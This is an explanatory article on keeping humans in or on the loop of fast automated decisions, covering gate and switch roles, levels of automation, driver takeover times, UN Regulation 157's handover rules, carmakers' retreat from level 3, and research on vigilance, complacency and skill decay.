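# Human-machine teaming in fast, high-stakes decisions: what a human in the loop can and cannot do

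## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop?

In human-machine teaming, a person and an automated system share a task, and each affects what the other does. Pilots work this way with autopilots, drivers with assisted steering, and military operators with software that detects and ranks targets. In many of these settings, the machine perceives, recommends or acts faster than a person can. The people who build or regulate such machines often promise that a human will stay "in the loop", but that phrase can describe very different jobs.

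Suppose a car has three automated functions. It changes lanes only after the driver confirms the manoeuvre, so there is clearly a human in the loop. It picks its own route around traffic without waiting for approval, though the driver can override it. In an emergency, it brakes before the driver can react, so the driver effectively has no part in the decision.

In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use a car like this one to argue that "in the loop" and "on the loop" name two different kinds of causal contribution. They object that people apply "human in the loop" both to an annotator whom a learning system repeatedly queries for labels and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring algorithm. The annotator's answers help produce the result, but the manager may never affect it.

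### Gates and switches

In the strict sense, a human in the loop is a person who must act before the system's decision takes effect. Baum and Laux compare this person to a gate. A human on the loop can stop or change a decision that otherwise takes effect without them, and Baum and Laux compare this person to a switch. Imagining the person absent shows which role they have. The driver is a gate for lane changes because the car never changes lanes without the driver's confirmation. For routing, the same driver is a switch, since the car follows a route even if the driver ignores it.

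A gate is necessary for every output, however carelessly the person operates it. A driver who presses "confirm" without looking is still in the loop, because the lane change could not have happened without the press. A switch is necessary only for the outputs that the person changes. If a driver watches the route and leaves it alone, their attention makes no causal difference to that route, though they would have objected to a bad one. If the driver overrides the route, they become necessary for the new one.

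Both roles apply to a particular decision, so one driver can hold several roles at once. The driver is also a gate for the destination, since the car cannot set one itself. Whether "the car" has a human in the loop depends on which decision is meant. This vocabulary is a proposal. Baum and Laux chose not to survey how other writers use the terms, and many of those writers use "in the loop" for anyone near the machine.

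For emergency braking, it also matters when the correction happens, and Baum and Laux distinguish three modes. In the synchronous mode, a person corrects a decision while it is still open, as when a driver rejects a route. In the asynchronous mode, a person reviews what the system has done, perhaps through daily logs or a weekly audit, and adjusts it or has it retrained to improve later decisions. In the anticipatory mode, a person sets limits before the system operates. A driver who cannot intervene in the half-second of an emergency stop may still be able to set the braking's sensitivity or trigger distance beforehand, perhaps within legal limits.

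Human review is synchronous if it can still change the decision being reviewed and asynchronous if it can't, however much time has passed. An overnight review is synchronous if the system holds its decisions until someone has looked at them, while a review one minute after a car has braked is asynchronous.

An operating envelope is the set of conditions, chosen in advance, within which a system may act. Every design choice constrains what a system later does, but Baum and Laux argue that limits set beforehand count as human control only if they apply to a live system in a specific context of use, and if the person can revise them after seeing how the system behaves. For example, a trigger distance is a form of control if an operator can change it after a month of false alarms, but only a design choice if the factory fixes it permanently.

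The anticipatory mode matters most for fast systems because it can still work when there is no time for the others. Baum and Laux suggest this is true of AI agents that act quickly and in large numbers, although they leave the fuller argument to later work. The drawback is that the person who chooses the trigger distance has to do so without seeing the child, plastic bag or lorry that will one day set off the system. Military policy already relies on this kind of control. The US Department of Defense's 2012 directive on autonomous weapons asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) cites the Congressional Research Service's reading that this requires human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, but not real-time control.

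### Stages and levels of automation

Gates and switches apply when an output takes effect, but much of the automation in a fast decision comes earlier. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

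In the lane change, the car's sensors find the other vehicles, and its software estimates the gaps between them and proposes the manoeuvre. After the driver confirms, the car steers. The driver only says yes or no at one stage, using information that mostly comes from the car. Emergency braking automates all four stages. A wing-mirror lamp that lights up when another car is in the blind spot automates only the acquiring and analysing of information, and leaves the driver to choose and steer. The driver's job is different with each of these systems, though all three might be labelled "driver assistance".

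Researchers commonly use a ten-level scale to describe how far automation goes at the choosing stage. The scale goes back to Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a report on remotely controlled underwater vehicles. The table paraphrases the scale and adds a last column showing what happens if the person does nothing.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
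|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | No action |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | No action |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | No action |
| 4 | Suggests one option | No action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | No action |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only on request | The action goes ahead |
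| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its own rules call for it | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Acts without regard to the person | The action goes ahead |

Baum and Laux point out that the step from level 5 to level 6, though only one increment on the scale, changes the person's role from approving an action to vetoing it. For example, a car at level 5 would display a proposed lane change and wait for approval. If the driver was looking at a child on the back seat, the car would stay in its lane. At level 6 it would display the same manoeuvre, count down a few seconds and move over unless the driver objected. The sensors, software and screen display could be identical at both levels, but at level 6 the distracted driver would get the lane change, even in the one case in a thousand where the software had overlooked a motorcycle.

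The veto window is the time between a machine announcing an action and carrying it out, during which a person can stop it. The usefulness of level 6 depends on the length of this window. If it is shorter than the time a person needs to notice, understand and press the button, the person is in practice at level 7, where the machine informs them only after it has acted. Baum and Laux reason similarly that although a driver may have a pedal, automatic emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to count as correcting it in the moment.

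Requiring a person's approval is not always safer than giving them a veto. An approval requirement guards against wrong actions, but it also lets inattention block right ones. For a lane change, that does little harm, since the car just stays behind a lorry for longer. For an interceptor that has to launch before a missile arrives, a missing approval could be the worst outcome. Which default is better depends on how harmful it is to act wrongly compared with failing to act, and on how often the machine and the person each make those errors. Parasuraman and colleagues made a similar point when they asked designers to judge automation first by its effects on human performance, and then by its reliability and by how serious the consequences of its decisions are.

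### Who watches and who responds in an automated car

*Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a standard from the engineering body SAE International, sets out a separate scale for cars, from level 0, with no driving automation, to level 5, with full automation. The familiar terms "level 2" and "level 3" come from this standard. It assigns levels according to the roles of the human user, the driving automation system and the rest of the vehicle, as SAE International (2018) explained in an earlier edition. The levels differ mainly in whether the driver must watch the road and take over when the automation cannot continue.

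At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver must watch the road the whole time and intervene when necessary. The driver must do this because a level 2 system detects and responds to objects and events only to a limited extent, while at levels 3 to 5 the system does all of the detecting and responding (SAE International, 2016).

At level 3, the car takes over the monitoring. The driver may attend to something else but must respond to a takeover request, a signal from an automated vehicle telling the driver to resume control. SAE International calls this a "request to intervene", which its early summary of the levels, *Automated driving*, describes as a notification that the driver should promptly begin or resume driving. At level 4, nobody in the car has to respond. Just Auto's *SAE levels of driving automation* reproduces an older wording of the standard, in which a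 level 3 system works on the expectation that the human will respond appropriately, while a level 4 system performs the whole driving task even if the human does not.

When SAE revised the standard in 2021, it clarified that a level 3 car may have some automated fallback and that a level 4 car may give its occupants some alerts, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. The distinction between the two levels therefore depends on whether the design relies on someone responding to an alert, not on whether the car gives one.

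These levels do not correspond exactly to gates and switches. A level 2 driver is a switch, because the car steers by default and the driver must watch constantly and correct it. A level 3 driver need not pay constant attention while the system is driving, and so is poorly placed to correct it unprompted. When the takeover request comes, the driver becomes closer to a gate, because the design depends on a human action for the drive to continue normally. A car may also require approval for lane changes, but this does not affect its SAE level.

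The SAE scale of driving automation does not cover emergency braking. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2018) covers systems that drive "on a sustained basis", and a braking intervention lasts only a moment. SAE International notes that crash-avoidance features may accompany driving automation at any level, and that from level 3 upwards avoiding crashes is part of what the automated driving system does. The scale also excludes warning systems, since they neither automate the driving nor change the driver's role in it. A car at level 0 can therefore still brake on its own, faster than its driver could. This gap matters for fast decisions, and it is a reason not to treat the SAE level as a measure of how much authority the human has.

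### Judging beside the machine and judging through it

Two people at the same decision point can form their judgments in quite different ways, as Baum and Laux illustrate with examples from medicine. A radiologist judges beside the machine when she reads a mammogram on which software has flagged likely abnormalities. She looks at the image herself, considers the patient's history and decides whether to order more tests. A surgeon with an augmented-reality display judges through the machine. The display combines earlier scans, live sensor data and an AI system's classification of the tissue, and the boundary of a tumour appears in the surgeon's field of view as if it were visible through the flesh.

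Baum and Laux call these arrangements complementary and hybrid, and distinguish them by whether the person could in principle have formed the same judgement by independent means. The radiologist could, but the surgeon could not, because without the overlay there is nothing to see. The difference is one of degree, and most cases fall somewhere in between. A driver who checks the mirror and looks over a shoulder before confirming a lane change is judging mostly independently of the car. If the same driver looks only at a screen on which the software has drawn the surrounding vehicles, the judgement depends largely on the software, and the driver will not see a motorcycle that the software has missed.

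Both gates and switches can judge either beside the machine or through it, and all four combinations occur. A judge who weighs a risk score alongside the facts of the case is a gate who judges beside the machine, and the surgeon with the overlay is a gate who judges through it. An operator who watches a fleet of warehouse robots on camera and stops one when something looks wrong is a switch who judges beside the machines, with an independent view of them.

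Designers should worry most about a person who can override a machine but whose judgment the machine has shaped. Baum and Laux describe a clinician in an intensive care unit who supervises a system that raises alarms about deteriorating patients. The clinician can override the system's priorities, but after long use, its predictions have shaped the clinician's sense of what a patient in danger looks like. That influence remains even when the clinician disagrees with a particular alarm. Oversight requires judgment that is at least partly independent of the system, and long exposure reduces that independence. The case is hypothetical, so it shows that the problem is possible but not how common it is.

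A surgeon may well operate better with an overlay that marks tissue boundaries than without one. But the surgeon's agreement is weak evidence that the system has drawn a boundary in the right place, because the surgeon is judging the tissue through that same overlay.

An augmented decision-maker is a person whom a machine helps to acquire information, analyse it or choose while making a decision. The term covers both the radiologist and the surgeon. Help at any of these stages counts, so the driver with the blind-spot lamp is augmented even though SAE does not count the lamp as driving automation. The driver whose car brakes by itself is not augmented, at least for that decision, because the driver does not make it. The term does not imply that the help improves the decision.

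Experts disagree about whether to call such a pair a team. The National Academies report, which a US expert committee wrote with military uses in mind, defines a human-AI team as one or more people and one or more AI systems that must collaborate and coordinate to complete a task. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman argues that words like "teammate" raise expectations that designers cannot meet, and that "supertool" or "active appliance" would make it clearer that the human is in control and the machine serves the human's goals.

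The committee concedes that current AI systems fall well short of a good teammate. It keeps the word because it thinks interdependence makes a team. A soldier relies on a helmet and a map, but neither adapts to the soldier, whereas an AI system with some autonomy has to coordinate with the people around it. Soldiers have also long worked with animals. The committee denies that a team implies equal authority, and reports wide agreement in the field that the human should be in charge. The two sides therefore disagree less than their vocabulary suggests. The remaining worry is practical, that the word "team" may lead users to expect more of a machine than it can do.

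### From a position to actual control

Being a gate or a switch gives a person a position in the process, but using that position takes more. Baum and Laux reserve the term "human overseer" for someone who has systematic preparation and is in a position to monitor consciously and intervene, so as to reduce the risks from the AI substantially. They leave open how much reduction is enough, because there is no agreed measure of "safe enough". A person who clicks "approve" on every case without exercising judgement is in the loop but does not meet the definition.

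Baum and Laux argue from this, counterintuitively, that a well-prepared switch under the EU's AI Act may protect people better than the perfunctory gate that the older General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) seems to encourage. Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions "based solely on automated processing", and the natural way to satisfy it is to insert a human gate. Article 14 of the AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk systems. The argument is about the structure of the rules and does not show that real overseers perform well.

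One person can be both a gate and an overseer. A driver may be a gate for some of the car's decisions and the overseer of the rest, and often no second person is available. Baum and Laux treat this as a design problem, since a person engaged in running a process can lose the distance needed to criticise it. They propose either a separate overseer at another level of the organisation, who looks for patterns across many decisions, or a display that shows the operator when there is a disagreement with an independent benchmark.

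A NATO working group, whose conclusions the National Academies report summarises, listed five conditions for a person to have meaningful control of a system. The person must be free to choose, be able to affect what the system does, have time to engage with it and change its behaviour, understand the situation well enough, and be able to predict what the system and its surroundings will do.

The condition about time depends on the time budget, the interval between the first usable warning and the last moment when a response still helps. A veto window may cover only part of that interval, or may open when most of it has passed. The conditions about understanding and prediction are close to the older concept of situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to happen next. A driver who looks up from a phone at a takeover request may have both hands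 on the wheel within the time budget and still lack situation awareness.

People can also have enough time and information and fail to use them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice, or to treat the absence of a warning as a sign of safety, despite available evidence to the contrary. For example, a driver who sees a hazard may still fail to act when no warning has sounded. Complacency is checking an automated system less often than its real failure rate warrants, so rarely checking a very reliable system may be sensible.

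When a person approves a machine's choice without adding information or judgement that could have changed it, the approval is ratification. The choice still cannot take effect without that approval, so the number of human approvals is a poor measure of human control. A better measure is causal responsibility, the share of an outcome that a person's own contribution explains, which is distinct from blame or legal liability. If a driver confirms a lane change on a screen that does not show a nearby motorcycle, a court may well hold the driver liable, even though the driver contributed almost nothing to the choice. Meaningful human control, as the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven define it, is more demanding than the NATO list. It requires that human reasons guide the system and that an identifiable person can properly answer for it.

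## How quickly can a driver take back control?

Across more than a hundred experiments, drivers took a little under three seconds on average to start steering or braking when they had to take over from an automated car. But a driver who has started to steer may not yet understand the traffic. And over many thousands of handovers, some drivers will be much slower than average.

### From the alert to a stable car

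Suppose a driver is reading a tablet at 130 km/h when the car detects roadworks and sounds an alert. The driver must notice the alert, look up, and work out where the lane goes, how fast the traffic ahead is moving and whether anything is alongside. The driver then chooses between braking and changing lanes, acts, and brings the car back to a steady speed and position. These steps can overlap, since the driver can reach for the wheel while still making sense of the scene.

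*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) measured takeover time from the request, or from the critical event on the road, to the driver's intervention. Many experimenters record an intervention when the steering wheel has turned 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved 10% of the way. Takeover time therefore leaves out the last step, stabilising the car, and does not show that the driver has finished understanding the situation.

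Drivers get their hands on the wheel before they gain situation awareness because the movement requires so little knowledge. An alarm is enough to prompt it whatever the road looks like, whereas understanding the traffic requires looking in several places and judging how things are moving. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) reviewed 100 articles on handovers. They cite two studies in which the time drivers took to get physically ready hardly changed between traffic scenarios, perhaps because the movement is largely a reflex. They therefore measure takeover time up to the first conscious input rather than to hands on the wheel. In practice, though, they use the same thresholds of 2 degrees and 10%, which a startled driver could pass without understanding the situation. In a preprint of the review, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025)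 used the term "rush control" for how a driver responds when forced to act before finishing the mental work.

Zhang and colleagues describe an experiment in which moving the arms from another task to the controls took longer than perceiving and processing the alert, especially when the arms had far to go. So a driver holding a tablet loses time even if the alert is clear.

### What 129 studies found

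Zhang and colleagues gathered 129 studies, which reported 520 average takeover times from 4,556 participants. Those averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds. The longest came from an experiment in which the car gave drivers a 60-second countdown and they used some of it, so it does not show that drivers need 20 seconds. Near the bottom of the range, participants took an average of 0.87 seconds to brake for a conspicuous red stop sign.

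To separate the causes, the researchers analysed the data in three ways. They compared pairs of conditions within the same experiment, which supports causal claims but left only 4 to 17 studies for each comparison. They also correlated 18 study features with takeover time across all the studies, though these differed in many ways at once. Finally, they fitted a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the effect of each factor with the others held constant and allows each study its own baseline. The model predicts a takeover time of 2.15 seconds for its reference case, which is an urgent situation in a car at level 3 or above, with an audible alert, a visual task that leaves the driver's hands free and no other traffic to consider.

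| Factor | Pairs within one experiment | Averages across studies | Model (reference case 2.15 s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urgency | 1.35 s slower with a longer time budget | 3.95 s at low urgency, 2.25 s at high | 3.43 s at low urgency |
| Handheld device | 1.33 s slower with one | 3.61 s with one, 2.54 s without | 2.71 s with one |
| Audible alert | 1.41 s faster than a visual alert alone | 2.80 s with sound, 2.33 s without | 2.66 s without sound |

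The last row shows why one method would not have been enough. Audible alerts shortened takeover times once the researchers allowed for differences between studies, but in the raw averages, drivers who heard an alert were slower than drivers who did not. The studies with audible alerts more often tested highly automated cars, whose drivers tended to have more time to take over and something else to do. Vibration also shortened takeover times, and the model's estimate for the reference case is 1.80 seconds when the car adds it. Each paired comparison of alert types draws on five or fewer studies, so the direction of the effect is more certain than the figure of 1.41 seconds.

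Urgency has a large effect on takeover time because drivers take longer when they have more time. A sensible driver with ten seconds checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat before touching the controls. Takeover time therefore reflects willingness to hurry as well as ability. This may also be why Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age, even in experiments that compared people in their twenties with people of about 70.

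Drivers also get faster with practice, responding about a second sooner on their second takeover than on their first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, so the published averages probably understate how long a driver needs the first time.

A later meta-regression of 51 studies also found that alerts shorten takeover times and that longer time budgets lengthen them, by about 1.8% for each extra second. But it associates heavier traffic with faster takeovers and urgent requests with slower ones, whereas Zhang and colleagues found slower takeovers in heavier traffic and faster ones in urgent situations. An urgent-sounding request is not the same as an urgent situation, which may explain part of the conflict, but the effect of traffic remains unsettled.

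### Fast takeovers and good takeovers

A driver can take over in a second but do it badly. Zhang and colleagues cite several experiments in which drivers under high mental workload or with short time budgets responded quickly but braked or steered violently. The review of 51 studies likewise found that shorter takeover times went with harder acceleration, more wandering in the lane and moderately more crashes. An obstacle close ahead makes drivers respond faster and also makes a crash more likely, so these findings don't show that slower takeovers would be safer.

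Researchers do not agree on how to score the quality of a takeover. Liang and colleagues counted 38 indicators in the literature, from lateral acceleration to heart rate, and some of them conflict. A common one is the minimum time to collision, which measures how close in time the car came to hitting something. A driver can score well on it by braking abruptly, but passengers find that uncomfortable and it may surprise the driver behind.

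Most of the experiments also took place in simulators, and only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues compared the 2.72-second average with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, whose averages ran from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, and calculated an overall mean of 1.14 seconds. People may well respond faster when the danger is real. However, if the manufacturers' drivers were paid to watch the road, as test drivers usually are, their times are weak evidence of how fast a customer who is reading would respond. Zhang and colleagues think simulators may correctly show which conditions slow drivers down even if the measured times are inaccurate.

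### The slowest drivers in a million handovers

Safety depends more on the drivers who are slow to take over than on the average driver. Zhang and colleagues found that the mean and standard deviation of takeover time rise together, with a correlation of 0.82. Conditions that slow the typical driver also widen the gap between that driver and the slowest ones.

A worked example shows how much this matters. At 130 km/h a car covers about 36 metres a second, so it travels 90 metres in 2.5 seconds, about 250 metres in 7 seconds and about 360 metres in 10. Now assume that takeover times follow a lognormal distribution, a bell curve on a logarithmic scale with a long tail of slow responses, and that the median is 2.5 seconds and the log standard deviation 0.5. The share of drivers who take longer than *t* seconds is then

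P(T > t) = 1 − Φ( ln(t / 2.5) / 0.5 ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Seven seconds lies 2.06 standard deviations above the median, and about 2% of drivers take longer than that. Ten seconds lies 2.77 above it, which leaves about 0.3%. The table multiplies these shares by a million handovers and shows what happens when the assumptions change a little.

| Assumed median | Assumed log standard deviation | Slower than 7 s, per million | Slower than 10 s, per million |
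|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 s | 0.5 | 20,000 | 2,800 |
| 2.5 s | 0.6 | 43,000 | 10,000 |
| 3.5 s | 0.5 | 83,000 | 18,000 |

The distribution is illustrative. Its mean, 2.8 seconds, is close to the one in the meta-analysis, and researchers find that takeover times have a long right tail, but nobody has measured these parameters on the road. The distribution is useful for showing how sensitive the tail is to the median. Adding one second to the median, which is less than the effect of a handheld device in the paired experiments, makes responses slower than 10 seconds more than six times as common.

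These late responses would not necessarily lead to crashes, since the car may slow down or stop by itself. But a smooth curve probably understates the worst cases, because a driver who has fallen asleep does not belong on the same curve as one who is reading, and average takeover times leave out participants who never responded. Zhang and colleagues warn that their data cannot support estimates of crash risk or a general rule about how much time is safe.

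### How much time should the car give?

Experimenters often give distracted drivers seven seconds to take back control. Liang and colleagues cite work suggesting that this is too little, including a 2013 experiment in which drivers given seven seconds still had poor situation awareness. Researchers recommend time budgets from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because they test different situations and have different goals. One team looked for a handover that was both safe and efficient and settled on 10 seconds. Another team asked older people how the handover felt, and they preferred 45 seconds to 15.

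Liang and colleagues propose that the car should set the budget for each handover as

time budget = predicted takeover time + takeover buffer.

The buffer is the time left after the driver's first conscious input, when the driver still has to finish the manoeuvre and steady the car. It also allows for errors in the prediction. Across ten studies that recommended a time budget, Liang and colleagues found an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds and an average buffer of 6 seconds, and they suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time. That ratio is uncertain because eight of the ten studies recommended a budget at least as long as the longest one they tested, so the average buffer partly reflects the researchers' choice of budgets. A safer conclusion is that a budget equal to the takeover time is much too short.

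Liang and colleagues hypothesize that outcomes improve as the time budget grows past the takeover time, then level off, and then slowly get worse because a driver may treat a very early request as a false alarm. They have not measured this curve.

To adapt the time budget, the car would have to predict how long this driver will take, from signs such as where the driver is looking and how heavy the traffic is. It would also have to detect the problem early enough. At 130 km/h, it would have to recognise an obstacle about 250 metres away to give the driver seven seconds, and about 540 metres away to give 15 seconds. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend longer-range sensors and communication between vehicles, and expect little from new kinds of alert. They would also forbid handheld tasks wherever a takeover might be urgent.

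### What the car must do if nobody responds

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out a handover sequence for cars that keep their lane and speed without driver input on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. The first version, in force from January 2021, allowed speeds up to 60 km/h. The January 2023 amendment raised the limit to 130 km/h, but above 60 km/h the car must be able to change lanes by itself while coming to a safe stop.

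When the car needs the driver to take over, it must issue a takeover request, which the regulation calls a "transition demand". The demand combines a visual signal with a sound, a vibration or both, and the car must immediately shut off any film or game on its own displays. Meanwhile it keeps driving. Within four seconds it must escalate the warning and, if it is moving, include a vibration. If the driver still has not taken over, the car begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre" at least ten seconds after the demand started. It switches on the hazard lights, normally brakes at no more than 4 m/s² and stops in the safest place it can reach, which is its own lane if it cannot change lanes. The system then switches off, and the car will not move again without the driver.

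For an event known in advance, such as a motorway exit, the demand to take over must come early enough for the car to stop before reaching it. A car that holds 130 km/h for ten seconds and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 520 metres. For an unexpected event, such as a fallen load, the regulation requires the demand as soon as the car detects the problem but does not guarantee any particular distance. After a severe failure, the car may start the stopping manoeuvre immediately.

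The ten seconds are therefore a minimum wait before the car starts to stop, and the driver may have less time than that to avoid an obstacle. If a collision is imminent, the car itself must brake or swerve, whether or not it has issued a takeover request. Under this design, a driver who responds late should end up in a stationary car rather than a crash. A stationary car on a motorway is still a hazard, so slow responses create risk even when the system works as designed.

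Under the regulation, a driver who responds to a demand by simply taking hold of the wheel gets control only once the car has confirmed that the driver is attentive, for example by detecting that they are looking at the road or the mirrors. A driver can also take over by steering firmly, by braking or accelerating with a hand on the wheel, or by using the off switch. Checking where the driver is looking does not establish what the driver has understood.

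To detect sleeping or absent drivers, the car has to monitor the driver's availability throughout the drive. It must register at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or deliberate head movement, within the past 30 seconds. Otherwise it warns the driver, and after at most 15 seconds of warning it issues a transition demand. In the worst case, a driver could be asleep for 45 seconds before the ten-second wait begins.

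Regulators are still amending these rules, so a designer needs the 2023 text and its later supplements. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations, lists another supplement, on cars that can activate the system in more than one territory, for a vote in March 2027. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 5 to the 01 series of amendments* (2026) describes a plan to exempt lane-keeping systems from Regulation 157 if authorities have already approved them under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

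### Why Mercedes and BMW withdrew level 3

Two carmakers that sold level 3 systems have backed away from them. Mercedes-Benz offered Drive Pilot on the S-Class and the EQS, and in 2023 became the first company to win approval for a level 3 system in the United States. BMW's system, Personal Pilot L3, reached German buyers in March 2024. BMW Group had promised in *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023) that drivers could turn to other activities at up to 60 km/h.

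BMW dropped the level 3 option from the 7 Series facelift of spring 2026. It cited limited benefit to customers and a lack of demand, according to heise online's *Autonomous Driving*. Joachim Post, its head of research and development, said in March 2026 that demand was too low to make level 3 profitable but that BMW would return to it if a viable business model emerged, S&P Global reports. BMWBlog found in the German price list that the option cost €6,000, while a hands-off system on the iX3 that requires the driver to watch the road cost €1,450. The level 3 system did not work in roadworks, in rain or below 3°C.

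Mercedes gave a similar explanation. Its chief technology officer, Jörg Burzer, said that a company that moves too early has to learn what customers want, according to Motor1's *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving*. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only up to about 40 mph, so it was useful in traffic jams but not in normal motorway driving. Mercedes now intends to improve its level 2 systems and then skip to level 4, which Burzer does not expect in a production Mercedes until after 2030. Stellantis shelved its level 3 programme in 2025 because of cost, the difficulty of validating it and limited consumer interest.

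These decisions do not show that handovers are unsafe. Neither BMW nor Mercedes gave drivers' failure to take over as a reason, and a safe product can still be too expensive for what it does. TechInsights' *BMW's L3 Retreat* (2026) accepts that the price and narrow operating conditions kept the system a novelty, but adds that "the underlying handover problem was managed rather than solved". This has some merit, because a low speed limit makes handover easier but the product less useful. At 60 km/h a car travels 167 metres in ten seconds, less than half as far as at 130 km/h. But that is an argument about design and does not show that drivers of these cars took over badly.

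S&P Global reports that other carmakers, from China to North America, have publicly confirmed plans for level 3, and it expects cheaper sensors and better computing to make the next generation more viable. It still forecasts that "level 2+", the industry's name for advanced level 2 systems, will grow much faster than level 3 between 2026 and 2030, partly because the manufacturer takes on liability at level 3. Level 2+ drivers are not guaranteed ten seconds' notice, so the design depends on them staying attentive while the car drives.

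## Why do people stop checking reliable machines?

Decades before level 2 cars went on sale, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why people are bad at watching a machine that rarely requires them to step in.

### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983) is mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from flight decks. Her argument starts with designers who regard the human operator as unreliable and automate as much as they can. The operator is left with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, which in practice means watching the automation and taking over when it goes wrong.

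Taking over requires manual skill. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, in a few actions, while a novice overshoots and then overcorrects. These skills fade without use, so an expert who has spent years monitoring may have become a novice again. The operator must also know how the plant behaves, which people find harder to recall the less they use that knowledge, and what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might enter the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to take over in a hurry doesn't get that time, and something has usually gone wrong already, so the job needs more skill than normal.

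People can't watch a display for very long when almost nothing happens on it, so designers add an alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. Making the operator keep a log does not help much, because people can copy down readings without taking them in. If the computer decides faster than a person and uses more data, the person can't check its decisions in real time and can only judge whether they look acceptable. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can.

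Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most operator training, because their operators get the least practice. She also worried that the first automated plants were relying on former manual operators, whose successors would never develop the same skills. Her remedies included simulator practice and some hands-on control in every shift. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If that was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant.

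Bainbridge based this argument on the nature of the tasks and supported it with earlier studies, but she did not measure how fast any of these abilities decline. The argument also combines several problems that later experiments have separated.

### Vigilance, complacency, awareness and skill

**Vigilance decline** is a fall in detection during a long, monotonous watch. Norman Mackworth, whose 1950 work Bainbridge cites, had people watch a clock hand that moved in regular steps and report when it jumped twice the usual distance, a dozen times every half-hour. They missed about 16% of the jumps in the first half-hour and 26% to 28% in each of the next three. Bainbridge's claim that effective watching becomes "impossible" after half an hour is too strong, since Mackworth's observers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps. But real failures are usually much rarer than the 24 jumps an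 hour in his experiment.

Complacency can develop sooner, and it depends on what else people are doing. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues (1992), in *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, gave 24 adults a simple flight simulation. They tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while software monitored four gauges and corrected faults. Each ten-minute block had 16 faults. When the software missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and the participant had ten seconds to catch the fault.

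For one group, the software caught the same number of faults in every block, always 14 of the 16 or always 9. For the other group, it alternated between the two rates. After the fourth block, people whose software varied were catching over 80% of the faults it missed, while detection stayed low in the group with constant software. The researchers were surprised that it made no difference whether the constant software caught 14 faults or 9. When they switched the software off for the last 20 minutes, the constant group improved but never caught up with the other group.

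Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, reported the same pattern among 40 people, with a clear difference after about 20 minutes. But when the gauges were their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, regardless of how the software behaved. So people in these experiments probably missed faults because they had other things to do and steady software gave them little reason to look, not because they had become unable to notice faults. Making machines fail more often to keep people alert would still be a mistake because, as Bainbridge pointed out, operators would stop trusting them.

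People can also look at the right display and fail to understand it. Endsley and Kiris (1995) automated a navigation task with an expert system, then made the system fail. Low situation awareness was associated with slower decisions after the failure. They thought people most likely lost awareness because they had gone from working things out to passively receiving the results. People who kept more control lost less awareness.

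But automation does not always reduce awareness. Endsley and David Kaber, in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), had 30 people do a dynamic control task at various levels of automation, with occasional failures. Automating the execution of decisions helped most in normal operation but made recovery from failures worse. When the computer chose between options, people had a lower workload and higher situation awareness, perhaps because they had more attention to spare.

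Skill decay is the slowest of these problems and the hardest to measure. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could mostly still scan their instruments and fly by hand, even if they said they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. This supports Bainbridge's worry about knowledge more than her worry about manual skill. But the experiment can't show how much skill the pilots had lost, because it had no earlier measurements of them.

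### When checking less makes sense

Checking a machine takes time and attention that a person could use elsewhere. A check is worth making when

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the machine has failed since the last check, *d* is the chance that a check catches the failure in time, *L* is the loss this would prevent and *c* is the cost of the check. If engineers make the machine ten times more reliable, *p* falls by a factor of ten, and many checks that used to be worthwhile no longer are. A person who responds by checking less often is behaving sensibly.

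The remaining failures are therefore harder to catch. Whether the pair becomes safer depends on whether the machine's failure rate falls faster than the share of failures the person catches. The numbers below are invented to illustrate this.

| Machine fails | Person catches | Failures that get through, per million decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 99% | 100 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5% | 95 |

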